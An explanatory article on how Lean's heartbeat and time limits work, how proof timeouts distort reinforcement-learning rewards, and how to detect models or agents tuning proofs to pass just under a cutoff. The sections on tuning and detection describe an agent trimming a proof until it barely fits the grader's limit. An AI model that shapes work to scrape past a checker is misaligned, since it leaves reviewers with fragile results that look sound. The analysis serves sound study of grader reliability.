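# Machine-generated proofs that pass just inside heartbeat and timeout limits

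## How Lean counts work and when it stops a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people, and increasingly AI models, write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Some proof attempts would run for hours or forever, so Lean stops after a fixed amount of work, measured in units called heartbeats. Programs that run Lean in bulk often add a time limit in seconds. A proof that barely fits within either limit can be mathematically correct and still fail the next time someone checks it. This matters particularly for machine-written proofs because developers train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and a proof that exceeds a limit gets no reward. A model might learn to write proofs that just fit the limit. The limit might instead filter out every proof that exceeds it, so that the remaining proofs look tailored to fit. A proof might also fall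 just within the limit by chance.

In *timeouts*, a thread on the Lean community's Zulip chat, the mathematician Macbeth (2023) described a proof file that passed on one machine but not on another. Macbeth was making minor edits to a file in Mathlib, the large mathematics library that Lean's users maintain, when Lean's server process died with a "(deterministic) timeout". The same version of the library seemed to compile fine elsewhere. Another contributor, Morrison, fetched that version, opened the same file and saw no error. Mario Carneiro, who also works on Mathlib, had predicted that the error was "unlikely to be reproducible, even by you", but Macbeth went through Morrison's steps and got the timeout again. The thread ends with a question about Macbeth's editor settings, and nobody in it found the cause.

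The odd part is the word "deterministic". Lean counts work instead of seconds precisely so that two machines will agree.

### From proof text to checked proof

A Lean theorem is a statement followed by a proof. Internally, the proof is one long expression in a formal language, and the statement is that expression's type, roughly as "integer" is the type of 7. Lean checks the proof by checking that the expression has that type. People rarely write these expressions by hand.

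People and models mostly write tactics, which are instructions for building the expression. *Running Lean at Scale*, an engineering post from Harmonic, a company that trains theorem-proving models, gives a small example that proves x · x = 4 if x is 2 or −2. The tactic `rcases` splits the hypothesis into its two cases, `rw` replaces x with its value, and `rfl` closes a goal whose two sides evaluate to the same result. A goal is whatever remains to be proved, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Some tactics take one small step, but others, such as `simp` (simplification) and `linarith` (linear arithmetic), run a search, so a line of six characters can require a huge amount of computation.

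Most of the trouble with heartbeats arises during elaboration, the stage at which Lean turns this text into the full expression. Lean runs the tactics, fills in what the author left out, and tests whether pairs of expressions are equal by definition. It also does instance search, finding the facts that give notation its meaning, such as which addition "+" stands for on a given type. The Lean Language Reference's *Instance Synthesis* describes this as a recursive search that may backtrack arbitrarily.

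The last step is the kernel, a comparatively small program that checks the finished expression from scratch, so a bug in a tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted. Lean's *Checker "official"* page lists the official kernel as C++ code that checks all of Mathlib in 33.7 minutes. Because every proof must pass the kernel's check, a high heartbeat limit cannot make a wrong proof pass. But a timeout is not evidence against a proof, because it means that Lean stopped without finding a mistake.

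### What a heartbeat is

The Lean Language Reference's *Timing* page defines the heartbeat count as the number of "small" memory allocations that a thread performs. A program can run several threads, or strands of execution, at once, and each has its own counter. Elaboration constantly builds new expressions, and each needs memory, so the number of allocations is a fair proxy for work. According to *lean_sys*, a Rust translation of Lean's C interface, a small allocation is at most 4,096 bytes. Each one adds the same amount to the count, whether it is 16 bytes or 4,000.

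Kyle Miller, a Lean developer, traced the counter into Lean's internals in Morrison's *let's not crank maxHeartbeats as low as possible* (2023) and reported that comparing expressions adds to it, as allocations do. Programmers can also increase the counter manually. The Reference suggests doing so to give "allocation-avoiding code" extra weight, which implies that the counter would otherwise understate the work such code does.

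Users set the heartbeat limit with an option called `maxHeartbeats`, which is measured in thousands of small allocations. Lean's internal count is in single allocations, so the API documentation says to divide it by 1,000 before comparing it with a user's setting. When people quote a heartbeat figure, they nearly always mean the larger unit. According to *Options*, a community listing of Lean's option texts, the default is 200,000 per command, so a theorem gets 200 million small allocations before Lean stops working on it.

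For a sense of scale, take the lemma that made the mathematician Terence Tao ask for help. Tao (2023), in *Running out of heartbeats*, reported that it needed 331,174 heartbeats and about 40 seconds. It failed under the default limit and passed at 400,000. Dividing the limit by the need gives the proof's headroom, here 400,000 / 331,174, or about 1.21. (The need belongs to one particular build of Lean and Mathlib, and it can move a lot when either changes.)

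Instance search has its own limit, `synthInstance.maxHeartbeats`, which defaults to 20,000. This limit applies to each search separately, and one theorem can trigger many searches. A single search can therefore reach its limit while the theorem has most of its budget left. Each search's allocations are also added to the thread's counter, so they use up the theorem's budget too.

Setting either option to 0 removes that limit. In *debugging typeclass failure involving timeout*, Buzzard (2024) set both to 0, and an instance search that had been timing out succeeded after 608 seconds on a fast machine.

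In *Heartbeats*, Dorais (2021) asked Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, when the counter resets. De Moura answered that it resets before each command, such as `theorem`, `def` or `#check`. Miller describes a raw counter that only goes up. Both accounts hold in practice because Lean records the counter's value when a command begins and measures from there. De Moura confirmed that breaking a long proof into lemmas therefore helps. A proof that needs 900,000 heartbeats fails under the default limit, while six lemmas of 150,000 each pass, for the same total work.

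### What happens at the limit

Lean stops a proof that exceeds its heartbeat limit only when the running code checks the limit. Lean's basic routines do this by repeatedly calling `checkSystem`, which compares the heartbeats since the start of the command with the limit and throws an exception if the proof has gone over. Aniva (2024), in *Execute monad with timeout*, asked whether setting the limit was enough to bound a piece of code. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, said yes, as long as the code calls `checkSystem` often enough, "which all the fundamental meta functions do". Code that never calls it can run past the limit indefinitely.

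Lean reports the exception as an error on the theorem. In *what are heartbeats?*, Protzenko (2023) repeatedly got the message "(deterministic) timeout at 'whnf', maximum number of heartbeats (200000) has been reached". Here `whnf` is the routine that partly evaluates an expression. Another name that often appears there is `isDefEq`, the test for equality by definition. The name shows where Lean detected that the limit had been reached, but the heartbeats may have been used elsewhere. In Tao's lemma, the error appeared at the second of two uses of the `convert` tactic. Miller wondered whether that one was "merely unlucky to be the last straw". Profiling then showed that each use took about 23 seconds, so the error appeared at the second mostly because it ran after the first.

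A proof cannot easily recover from a heartbeat timeout. Qian (2024), in *maxHeartbeats issue when migrating from v4.13.0 to v4.14.0*, was evaluating a proof-search program on thousands of test cases, each limited to 51,200 heartbeats, and used an ordinary try/catch so that one timeout would not end the run. This worked in Lean 4.13.0, but in 4.14.0 the first timeout ended the run because the Lean developers had deliberately changed what ordinary handlers catch. Code now has to use a special function, `tryCatchRuntimeEx`, to catch a timeout. According to the documentation of *Lean.CoreM*, the layer of Lean where the elaborator keeps its heartbeat budget, code there usually should not catch errors of this kind. A proof script that tries a computationally intensive tactic, with a lighter one as a fallback, will therefore generally not reach the fallback if the first tactic uses up the budget.

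Macbeth's crash differed from an error on a theorem because Lean's C++ code threw an exception that nothing caught, and the whole process went down. The same thing had happened a few months earlier in Macbeth's *stack overflow in linarith* (2023). A short arithmetic example crashed Macbeth's server with a heartbeat exception, while Floris van Doorn's copy of Lean worked on it for many minutes without finishing or crashing. Miller mentions a second heartbeat system in Lean, which counts calls to a C++ function and which apparently only a command-line timeout option can switch on. An editor passing that option on one person's machine could explain both incidents, but this is a guess that neither thread tested.

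### Where a setting applies

A Lean file can change its own limit with `set_option`, and the small word `in` decides how far the change reaches:

```lean
set_option maxHeartbeats 400000 in
theorem a : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl    -- limit 400,000

theorem b : 2 + 3 = 5 := rfl    -- limit 200,000 (default)

section
set_option maxHeartbeats 800000
theorem c : 3 + 3 = 6 := rfl    -- limit 800,000
theorem d : 3 + 4 = 7 := rfl    -- limit 800,000
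end

theorem e : 4 + 4 = 8 := rfl    -- limit 200,000
```

With `in`, the setting applies only to the next declaration. Without it, the setting lasts until the end of the current section or namespace, as Michael Rothgang explained in Weird's *set-option option docs?* (2025), or until the end of the file if there are no sections. In *A question about Lean*, Kocsis (2024) asked whether a raised limit would affect the project, the file or just the next proof, and called the documentation "surprisingly useless" on this point.

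Experts make this mistake too. Buzzard (2023), in *set_option maxHeartbeats with no "in"*, noticed that a line in Mathlib had, perhaps by accident, raised the limit for everything below it. Damiano Testa searched the library and found seven such lines in six files. When Testa added the missing `in`s, a proof almost 200 lines below one of them timed out at the default limit of 200,000. It had been passing on a raised limit that someone had set for a different theorem, and nothing near the proof showed this. Mathlib's style checker now warns about the form without `in`, as Nick_adfor (2025) found in *What happened to `set_option maxHeartbeats` in v4.25.0?*, but the file still compiles.

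Whoever runs Lean can also set an initial limit on the command line. For example, `-D maxHeartbeats=1000000` sets it to one million. A `set_option` inside the file overrides this value, so by default the proof's author controls its budget, and graders need a way to handle that.

Sometimes changing a setting seems to have no effect. In *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, Robert (2025) reports setting the limit to one million on the command line and one billion at the top of the file, but still getting an error that gave the maximum as 200,000. Jovan Gerbscheid asked whether something was dividing the limit by five locally, which would fit the command-line value but would mean that Lean had ignored the billion. Kevin Buzzard suspected that the setting had been made inside a section and lapsed when the section ended. Robert had no small reproducible example, and the question stayed open.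 Raising `maxHeartbeats` also does nothing for an instance search that has used up its own limit of 20,000. The two errors look similar, but they can be told apart by the option each message recommends.

Neither option gives a tactic its own time limit. In June 2023, Yang asked for a replacement for the Lean 3 tactic that set one (*How to set tactic timeout in Lean 4?*, 2023). Carneiro replied that none existed and that "this is a big problem".

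### Work that adds few heartbeats

A counter of small allocations will undercount any work that takes a long time without making many of them. Arithmetic on very large numbers is the clearest example. Multiplying two numbers of a million digits each takes noticeable time, but the result is a single object of several hundred kilobytes, far above the 4,096-byte ceiling, so the multiplication should make at most a handful of small allocations. *Options* lists a separate guard against the worst cases, a threshold of 256 above which Lean refuses to evaluate an exponent, to keep the system from "becoming unresponsive". This guard would be less necessary if the heartbeat limit reliably caught such computations.

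Compiled code can run for a long time without triggering the heartbeat limit, for two reasons. Lean's compiler tries to reuse the memory of objects that a program has finished with, so a well-written loop may run for minutes and allocate almost nothing. And a compiled function that does pure calculation has no reason to call `checkSystem`, so Lean wouldn't check even an accurate count until the function returned. Eric Wieser gave a practical example in Aniva's thread. The step of `linarith` that solves systems of linear equations had to be in CoreM, though Wieser would have preferred it elsewhere and wanted a way to write such code as an ordinary function that can still respond to interruption.

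It is harder to tell how well heartbeats measure the kernel's work. The kernel is C++ code outside CoreM, which Ullrich described as the only one of Lean's core layers "with any heartbeats concept". Still, kernel reduction (evaluating an expression step by step) creates new expressions, and Lean passes its options to the kernel with each declaration, so the kernel's work is not simply exempt from the count. But the kernel does arithmetic on large numbers through the same kind of fast routine as the rest of Lean, so a proof whose main step is "compute both sides and compare" can put most of its running time where heartbeats are least informative. Lean's documentation gives no rate for converting kernel seconds into heartbeats, and it would be unwise to assume one.

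*Options* describes a setting, `Elab.async`, that lets Lean spread elaboration over several threads. It is on in the editor and on the command line, but off by default for programs that drive the elaborator directly, which is one way to build a checking service. Lean can also run proof elaboration and kernel checking as background tasks. Each thread has its own counter, so Miller warned that a measurement taken on one thread could be unreliable if some of the work happens on another. The count a user sees in the editor may therefore not cover the same work as the count in a grading pipeline.

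Heartbeat counts don't show how much memory a program uses either. Siddhartha Gadgil asked de Moura whether 10 kilobytes per heartbeat was a reasonable rule of thumb, and de Moura said it depends on the program. A loop that repeatedly allocates and frees the same memory uses many heartbeats but little memory, he said, while a program that builds a few huge arrays uses a lot of memory but few heartbeats.

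### Heartbeats and seconds

A wall-clock timeout includes the work that heartbeats miss. The program that launched Lean starts a timer and kills the process when the time is up, whatever the process is doing. The limit therefore covers kernel checking, compiled code, arithmetic on large numbers and loading Mathlib.

The drawback of a timer is that its result also depends on how fast the machine runs. Suppose a pipeline with a 60-second limit receives Tao's lemma, which took about 40 seconds on his machine. The lemma passes on a similar machine, but if the machine is so busy that Lean runs at 60% of that speed, the same file needs 67 seconds and fails, even though the Lean version and the count of 331,174 heartbeats are unchanged. Busy machines are normal in large-scale training. Harmonic's system runs on the cheapest rented processors, which the cloud provider can take back at any moment,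 and the company aims to keep them at least 90% occupied. While the system worked on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it had nearly 500,000 processors running Lean at 95–100% utilisation.

A heartbeat limit mostly avoids those problems, but the Reference describes it only as "more deterministic across different hardware", not fully deterministic. For instance, when the editor reuses the result of an earlier step instead of running it again, Lean adds the old heartbeats back, and the restored figure is only an approximation, according to the CoreM documentation. The error is small enough to be harmless to a proof with headroom of 1.21, but it could determine whether one with 1.0001 passes.

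A proof that exceeds its heartbeat limit will probably fail again under the same build and settings, although Macbeth's file shows that this is not guaranteed. If a proof instead exceeds a time limit in seconds, it may well pass on a second try.

### How a timeout becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning for theorem proving, the model writes several attempts at the same theorem, called rollouts. A program called the grader runs Lean on each rollout and assigns a reward. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if the proof passes and 0 otherwise, so a correct proof that runs out of time gets the same reward as a proof with a false step.

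A common way to turn these rewards into changes in the model is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. It scores each rollout against the others for the same theorem. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. Training makes the text of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

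If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing proof gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If one of the two correct proofs runs on a slow machine and times out, the mean drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.33. The proof that still passes then gets +2.65, and the one that timed out gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. If both correct proofs time out, all eight rewards are 0, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations then set every advantage to zero, so the model learns nothing from that theorem even though it proved it twice.

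## The arithmetic of proofs that pass close to a cutoff

A pass/fail reward with a cutoff is the same for a proof that uses 5% of its budget as for one that uses 99%. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use such a reward as part of their training signal. Under a limit of 200,000 heartbeats, proofs that need 10,000 and 198,000 both receive a reward of 1, while a proof that needs 201,000 receives nothing. The reward therefore gives no credit for headroom, although headroom matters a great deal to anyone who has to check the proof later.

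Trained models won't necessarily write proofs that sit just under the limit, because the reward penalises neither running close to it nor leaving headroom. Whether proofs cluster near the limit depends on how they come to be near it.

### Chance, selection and tuning

Some proofs land near the limit by chance. Proofs vary in how much work they need, so a few will need 95% of whatever limit the pipeline has. How many depends on where the limit falls in the range of run times. Suppose the run times of a model's correct proofs are lognormal (their natural logarithms follow a bell curve), with a median of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm. Under a 60-second timeout, half of them pass, and about 17% of those that pass take more than 54 seconds, even though nobody aimed at the limit. If the median were 10 seconds, only about one passing proof in 5,000 would take more than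 54 seconds.

A pipeline that samples many proofs and keeps only those that pass is performing selection. This removes every proof above the limit but doesn't push run times towards the limit from below. If the pipeline samples independent proofs one at a time and keeps the first that passes, earlier failures don't affect later samples, so the kept proof has the same distribution of run times as any single sample that passes. The same result appears in research on p-hacking, the practice of trying several analyses and reporting one that is statistically significant. Faridani (2025) notes in *When is p-hacking detectable?* that if a researcher draws uncorrelated results and stops at the first significant one, the distribution of significant results keeps its shape.

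Tuning, or changing a proof until it fits, leaves a cluster of proofs just under the limit only when the edits are small. An agent might read Lean's timeout error, make a small edit and try again. If its draft needs 260,000 heartbeats and each edit saves 10%, the count falls to 234,000, then 210,600, then 189,540, which is under the 200,000 limit, so the agent stops. Any draft that starts above the limit and shrinks in steps of 10% will end up between 180,000 and 200,000. If the agent instead finds a better lemma that removes 70% of the work, the proof drops to 78,000 and looks like any other.

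Does reinforcement learning select or tune? In an idealised version, it only selects. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and Kim and Yun's objective has one. If training maximises the average reward minus β times that drift (measured as KL divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions), the best possible model has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

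Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes proof y, and r(y) is the reward. Every passing proof has a reward of 1, so training multiplies the probability of every passing proof by the same factor. If the starting model wrote ten proofs at 10,000 heartbeats for each one at 198,000, the trained model will too. GRPO's group normalisation changes the size of the factor, but the factor is still the same for any two passing proofs of the same theorem.

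In a real model, making one proof more likely also makes similar proofs more likely. If slow proofs fail more often, the model may drift towards whatever fast proofs have in common. Kim and Yun suggest that short timeouts favour short proofs in roughly this way. That would make proofs faster in general rather than produce a cluster just under the cutoff. An agent that revises its proofs in response to the error message seems more likely to cause such a cluster than the reward alone.

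### What happens on a rerun

If a proof's run times are lognormal, its chance of passing under a timeout in seconds is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(T/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where T is the timeout, m is the proof's median run time, σ is the standard deviation of the log run time, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The ratio T/m is the proof's headroom, so the chance of passing depends only on headroom and noise. For k independent runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ.

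*Taming Timeout Flakiness* (Berndt, Baltes and Bach, 2024) applies the same reasoning to software tests, defining a test's pass rate as the probability that its run time falls below its timeout. A test is flaky if it both passes and fails on the same code. In the tests the paper studied, which were for the large commercial database SAP HANA, timeouts caused 70% of flaky failures.

The numbers below are illustrative and based on a 60-second timeout and σ = 0.08, which puts about two runs in three within 8% of the median. The "slower machine" takes 20% longer on everything.

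| Median run time | Headroom | Passes one run | Passes one run on the slower machine | Passes at least once in eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 s | 1.33 | over 99.9% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 50 s | 1.20 | 99% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 57 s | 1.05 | 74% | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 60 s | 1.00 | 50% | 1% | 99.6% |
| 66 s | 0.91 | 12% | under 0.1% | 63% |
| 72 s | 0.83 | 1% | under 0.1% | 9% |

The proof with a median of 57 seconds, which is within the timeout, still fails about one run in four and nearly always fails on the slower machine. The proof with a median of 66 seconds usually fails a single run, but a pipeline that tries it eight times will probably accept it, because the fastest of eight runs typically takes about 59 seconds. Once accepted, it still has only a 12% chance of passing the next check.

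Retries therefore bring in more proofs but make the collection less reliable. With 100 proofs at 57 seconds and 100 at 66 seconds, checking each once accepts about 86 of the 200, and 65% of those would pass a second check. Allowing each up to eight tries accepts about 163, but only 50% of those would pass another check. Eight is not an unreasonable number of tries, and fewer tries have the same effect on a smaller scale. SAP reruns a failing test three times and generally accepts the change if one rerun passes. Under that rule, the 66-second proof would get through 39% of the time.

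These figures assume that the runs are independent. If all eight tries run at once on one overloaded machine, they will tend to pass or fail together, and in the extreme case the 63% falls back to 12%. The lognormal shape is also an assumption made for convenience. On a machine that occasionally stalls for a minute, even the 45-second proof would sometimes fail.

When the timer is noisy, the average reward over many runs rises with headroom up to a point, although any single run still earns 0 or 1. Making the 57-second proof 1% faster raises its chance of passing by about 4 percentage points, but the same speedup raises the 45-second proof's chance by less than 0.01 points. A noisy timer therefore rewards a model for getting a proof down to about 50 seconds and gives almost no extra reward for going faster. A noisier timer should thus train models to write proofs with more headroom, provided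 the noise doesn't prevent them from learning.

### The same calculation in heartbeats

A heartbeat count barely changes between runs of the same file on the same build of Lean, so σ is close to zero and the smooth curve in the formula becomes a step. A proof that uses 198,000 of 200,000 heartbeats will pass practically every time, so rerunning it won't reveal that its headroom is only 1.01.

Then someone updates Mathlib, and the proof uses 1.5% more heartbeats. The count rises to 200,970 and the proof fails. Retrying it or using a faster machine won't help, because the count will be the same. The proof's text and correctness haven't changed. It could have absorbed an increase of at most about 1%, while Tao's lemma, with its headroom of 1.21, could absorb almost 21%.

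Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each update moves a proof's count up or down by about 1% at random. After twelve updates the typical movement is about 3.5%, and the 198,000-heartbeat proof has about a 61% chance of still fitting. Tao's lemma would almost certainly still fit. (Library changes are often less gentle than this. A change to one tactic can double the cost of some proofs and leave the rest alone.)

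A proof that runs close to a time limit is quick to detect because it fails on some reruns. A proof close to a heartbeat limit can pass consistently for months and then fail on every run. Its heartbeat count shows how close it is to the limit, which rerunning it on the same build does not.

### What a lost proof does to the reward

Suppose a model writes eight proofs of a theorem. Three pass, four are wrong, and one is valid but times out. Under GRPO, if a fraction p of the group passes, every passing proof gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and every failing one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). With p = 3/8, the valid proof that timed out gets −0.77. If Lean had finished checking it, p would have been 1/2 and the proof's advantage would have been +1.0. Because of the timeout, the update pushes the model away from this proof instead of towards it. The timeout also raises the advantage of the three that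 passed from +1.0 to +1.29.

The penalty for a slow proof is largest on easy theorems, where the model already has plenty of faster ones. If the other seven proofs all pass, the slow one gets an advantage of −2.65, whereas counting it as valid would have given all eight an advantage of zero. The penalty is smallest on hard theorems, where a slow proof may be the best the model can do. If only one other proof passes, the slow one gets −0.38.

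Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, also sample eight proofs per theorem and add a penalty of 0.02 for a verification timeout. If the penalty is subtracted from a reward of 0, the valid proof in the first example gets about −0.81, slightly worse than a proof with a false step. The difference is tiny, but ranking a timeout below a false step is awkward because a good share of the timeouts in their training turned out to be valid proofs.

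How much damage this does depends on whether the model can learn to avoid it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, separates random errors from systematic ones. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format, and random if it affects correct answers regardless of what they look like. A model can learn to trigger or avoid only systematic errors.

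Random errors mostly weaken the signal. For a simpler variant of GRPO, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives the factor that scales the signal as 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If Lean accepts no wrong proofs and overloaded machines randomly lose 5% of the valid ones, the factor is 0.95, and learning slows slightly. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which has a further effect.

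A timeout depends partly on chance and partly on the proof. Whether the 57-second proof passes on a given run is random, but its running time is a property of the proof, and a model can learn to write faster ones. That change can be healthy, but it is a loss if the slow proof was the only one the model could produce.

### How to detect tuning

Every passing proof is below the limit, so a histogram of passing proofs always stops there, and many proofs can fall just below it even if none were tuned to fit. A list of proofs at 97%, 98% and 99% of the budget is not enough to show tuning. Evidence of tuning would be more proofs just below the limit than a smooth curve predicts, with an excess that moves when the limit moves.

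Economists developed a method for this kind of problem to study taxes. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews the work and distinguishes two kinds of threshold. At a kink, the slope of the incentive changes, as when a higher tax rate applies to income above some amount. At a notch, the level of the incentive jumps, as when crossing a line triggers a fixed charge. People who would have earned slightly more than the threshold arrange to earn slightly less, or report that they did, so the histogram of incomes shows a pile just below it. A proof cutoff is an extreme notch, since the reward drops from 1 to 0.

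*Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) describes the usual way to measure the pile. The researcher leaves out the incomes in a window around the threshold, fits a smooth polynomial to the rest of the histogram, and extends that curve across the window. The extended curve is the counterfactual, an estimate of the histogram without a threshold. The excess is the observed count minus the counterfactual.

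Suppose 10,000 proofs pass under a limit of 200,000 heartbeats and are sorted into bins 10,000 heartbeats wide. A curve fitted to the lower bins predicts 60 proofs in the last bin. Chance would typically move that count by about 8 either way, so a count of 65 would be unremarkable. A count of 140 would be 80 above the prediction and would need explaining.

The next step is to train the same model again with a limit of 400,000. If the excess came from tuning to the limit, it should disappear from the old bin and reappear just below 400,000. If it stays where it was, a more likely cause is something like a popular tactic that happens to use about 195,000 heartbeats. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) uses tax-policy changes for a similar purpose, and its comparison group helps determine the shape of the missing part of the curve.

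The method has several assumptions, and some are harder to meet for proofs than for incomes:

- Without tuning, the curve would run smoothly through the window. A batch of near-identical theorems could break this, because their proofs would all cost about the same.
- Tuning moves only proofs near the limit. If the model has instead become faster across the board, the curve fitted to the lower bins has shifted too, and the test will miss the change.
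- The measurement is precise compared with the width of the window. Heartbeats are suitable. With seconds, 8% noise smears a pile at 59 seconds over roughly 54 to 64, and the timeout then removes part of it.
- The runs under comparison differ only in the limit, with the same theorems, starting model and Lean build.

Interpreting a heartbeat count also requires knowing which limit applied. A file that raises its own `maxHeartbeats` has a different cutoff from its neighbours, so the histogram should show each proof's count as a fraction of its own limit. Where a pipeline has both heartbeat and time limits, only one may matter in practice. Milikic and colleagues allow 800,000 heartbeats, but their training runs also have a 60-second timeout. At the speed of Tao's lemma on his machine, 800,000 heartbeats would take about 97 seconds. The timer would stop such a proof first, so a search for a pile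 near 800,000 would miss proofs that finished just inside the timeout.

The biggest difference from taxes is that tax authorities can see incomes on both sides of the threshold. A notch normally leaves a gap in incomes just above the threshold, and Bertanha and colleagues show that, in their model without measurement noise, how strongly people respond can be calculated from the upper edge of this gap. With proofs, everything above the limit is missing whether or not anyone tuned anything. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) points out that extending a curve from the visible side of a threshold to the other takes strong assumptions.

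A better solution is to rerun the timed-out proofs with a much higher limit to see how far they go past the old one. Berndt and colleagues did something similar for SAP's tests, collecting a second set of run times with every timeout multiplied by ten. If proofs were tuned by small edits, the results should show a pile below the old limit and a dip above it, where the drafts would otherwise have been.

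A pile of proofs just inside the limit still wouldn't reveal how strongly the model responds to it. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) show in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that the amount of bunching carries no information about how strongly people respond to taxes if the underlying distribution can have any shape. A big pile might mean a strong response, or that many people were near the threshold anyway. Bertanha and colleagues get a range of answers for kinks by assuming a maximum steepness for the hidden part of the distribution curve, and recommend checking how much the range widens as that maximum rises.

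The absence of a pile is weaker evidence still. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, modelled researchers who search until a result crosses the significance threshold. This search produced a sudden jump in the curve at the threshold in all four settings they studied, but the expected hump beside it appeared only in some. Searching across independent datasets gave no hump. When two analyses were so similar that switching to the second could move a result only slightly past the threshold, a hump could appear, much as it does for the agent that trims 10% at a time. The jump is no use for proofs, because the cutoff creates one anyway, so only the hump is left, and it is the less reliable sign.

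P-values also have the advantage of a theory that heartbeat counts lack. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) and later work by Elliott and colleagues derive the shapes that a curve of honestly reported p-values can take, and under fairly general conditions it can't rise as p-values get larger. A curve of heartbeat counts might rise towards a limit even without tuning or selection, if most of the theorems are hard. Elliott and colleagues say that even with p-values, one can't in general distinguish p-hacking from publication bias (roughly, tuning from selection) without further assumptions. Faridani proves that some forms of selective reporting leave no trace in the curve, and that a small enough amount of any form is very hard to detect when true effects vary. A few tuned proofs among thousands could well escape notice in the same way.

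Checking the agent's edit log would often be an easier way to tell whether a proof was tuned than any of this analysis. If a draft hit the limit, the agent changed two lines to save time, and the new version passed at 99% of the budget, then that proof was tuned, regardless of the histogram's shape.

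## Training experiments that varied the timeout

If a timeout shapes the proofs a model learns to write, training the same model under different timeouts should produce different models. Two groups have tried this with Lean. Kim and Yun found that a limit of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30 seconds, while Milikic and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 60 seconds to 13 made their model worse. Both groups counted how many theorems the trained models could prove, but neither looked at how close the accepted proofs came to the limit.

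### Four limits for a small prover

Kim and Yun started from STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes a whole Lean proof in one go. They trained it on 10,000 samples drawn at random from a dataset of 3.26 million. For each theorem, the model wrote four proofs of at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments), with no reasoning text first. Lean then had 5, 10, 15 or 30 seconds to check each proof, depending on the training run. Kim and Yun tested the trained models on miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics exercises.

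The sample prompt in their paper sets `maxHeartbeats` to 0. With that header, only the timer limited a proof as a whole, although Lean's separate limit on instance search would still have applied.

Kim and Yun reward whole proofs that pass, but they also score individual tactics. If Lean rejects a proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05 and each tactic from the error onwards gets −0.1. If the check times out, every tactic gets 0. They then subtract the group's pass rate from these scores. With one pass among four proofs, a tactic after an error ends up at −0.35, but if the zeros go through the same formula, a tactic in a timed-out proof ends up at −0.25. Training would then discourage a slow proof slightly less than a wrong one. Milikic and colleagues instead penalize a slow proof more than a wrong one, by subtracting an extra 0.02 for a timeout.

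The 5-second limit gave the worst results. Even fairly simple proofs often took longer than that, so the model received too few rewards to learn from. The other three limits did much better, and Kim and Yun judged 15 seconds the best balance. They suggest that 10 or 15 seconds sometimes beat 30 because throwing out complicated proofs steers the model towards short, standard ones, a habit that carries over better to new problems. Long outputs in their setup were also more likely to contain mistakes.

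The result for 5 seconds is easy to believe, but the advantage of 15 seconds over 30 is much less certain because the whole benefit of training was small. At 15 seconds, training raised STP-Lean's score on the miniF2F test problems from 55.9% to 57.1% with 32 attempts per problem, and from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64. The larger gain is about six of the 244 test problems. A difference between two of the better timeouts could easily be only two or three problems, and Kim and Yun describe no repeated training runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance.

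The test itself may also be confounded. Kim and Yun report a checking limit of 15 seconds per attempt for their main setup and no separate limit for evaluation. If they tested every model with 15 seconds, the one trained with 30 was at a disadvantage, because some of the slower proofs it had learned to write would have timed out. It might have done best under a longer limit.

To support the explanation, Kim and Yun plot the longest response seen during training under each timeout. This is a rough measure of conciseness, because the 1,024-token ceiling caps it and the longest response may not reflect the typical one. In the main experiments, which all used a 15-second timeout, average length stayed stable across the reward schemes. Kim and Yun take this as a sign that the model wasn't improving simply by writing more. If the limit did favour short proofs, it may have mostly affected the longest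 ones.

### 13 seconds against 60

Milikic and colleagues could speed up training by shortening the timeout. In each training step, their 8-billion-parameter prover wrote eight proofs for each of 128 problems, and 64 Lean processes checked the 1,024 proofs. With a limit of 60 seconds per proof, checking took about 420 seconds of a 1,050-second step, during which the expensive GPUs that run the model had to wait. A limit of 13 seconds cut checking to about 90 seconds and the whole step to 720 seconds.

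They also tried a hybrid that allows the same 720 seconds but uses predictions from other AI models in place of results from unfinished checks. All three runs started from the same model and made one pass through about 21,800 problems in around 170 steps. The table gives the scores on all 488 miniF2F problems. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model proves in a single attempt, and pass@32 is the share it proves at least once in 32 attempts.

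| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean only, 60 s limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean only, 13 s limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |
| Hybrid | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |

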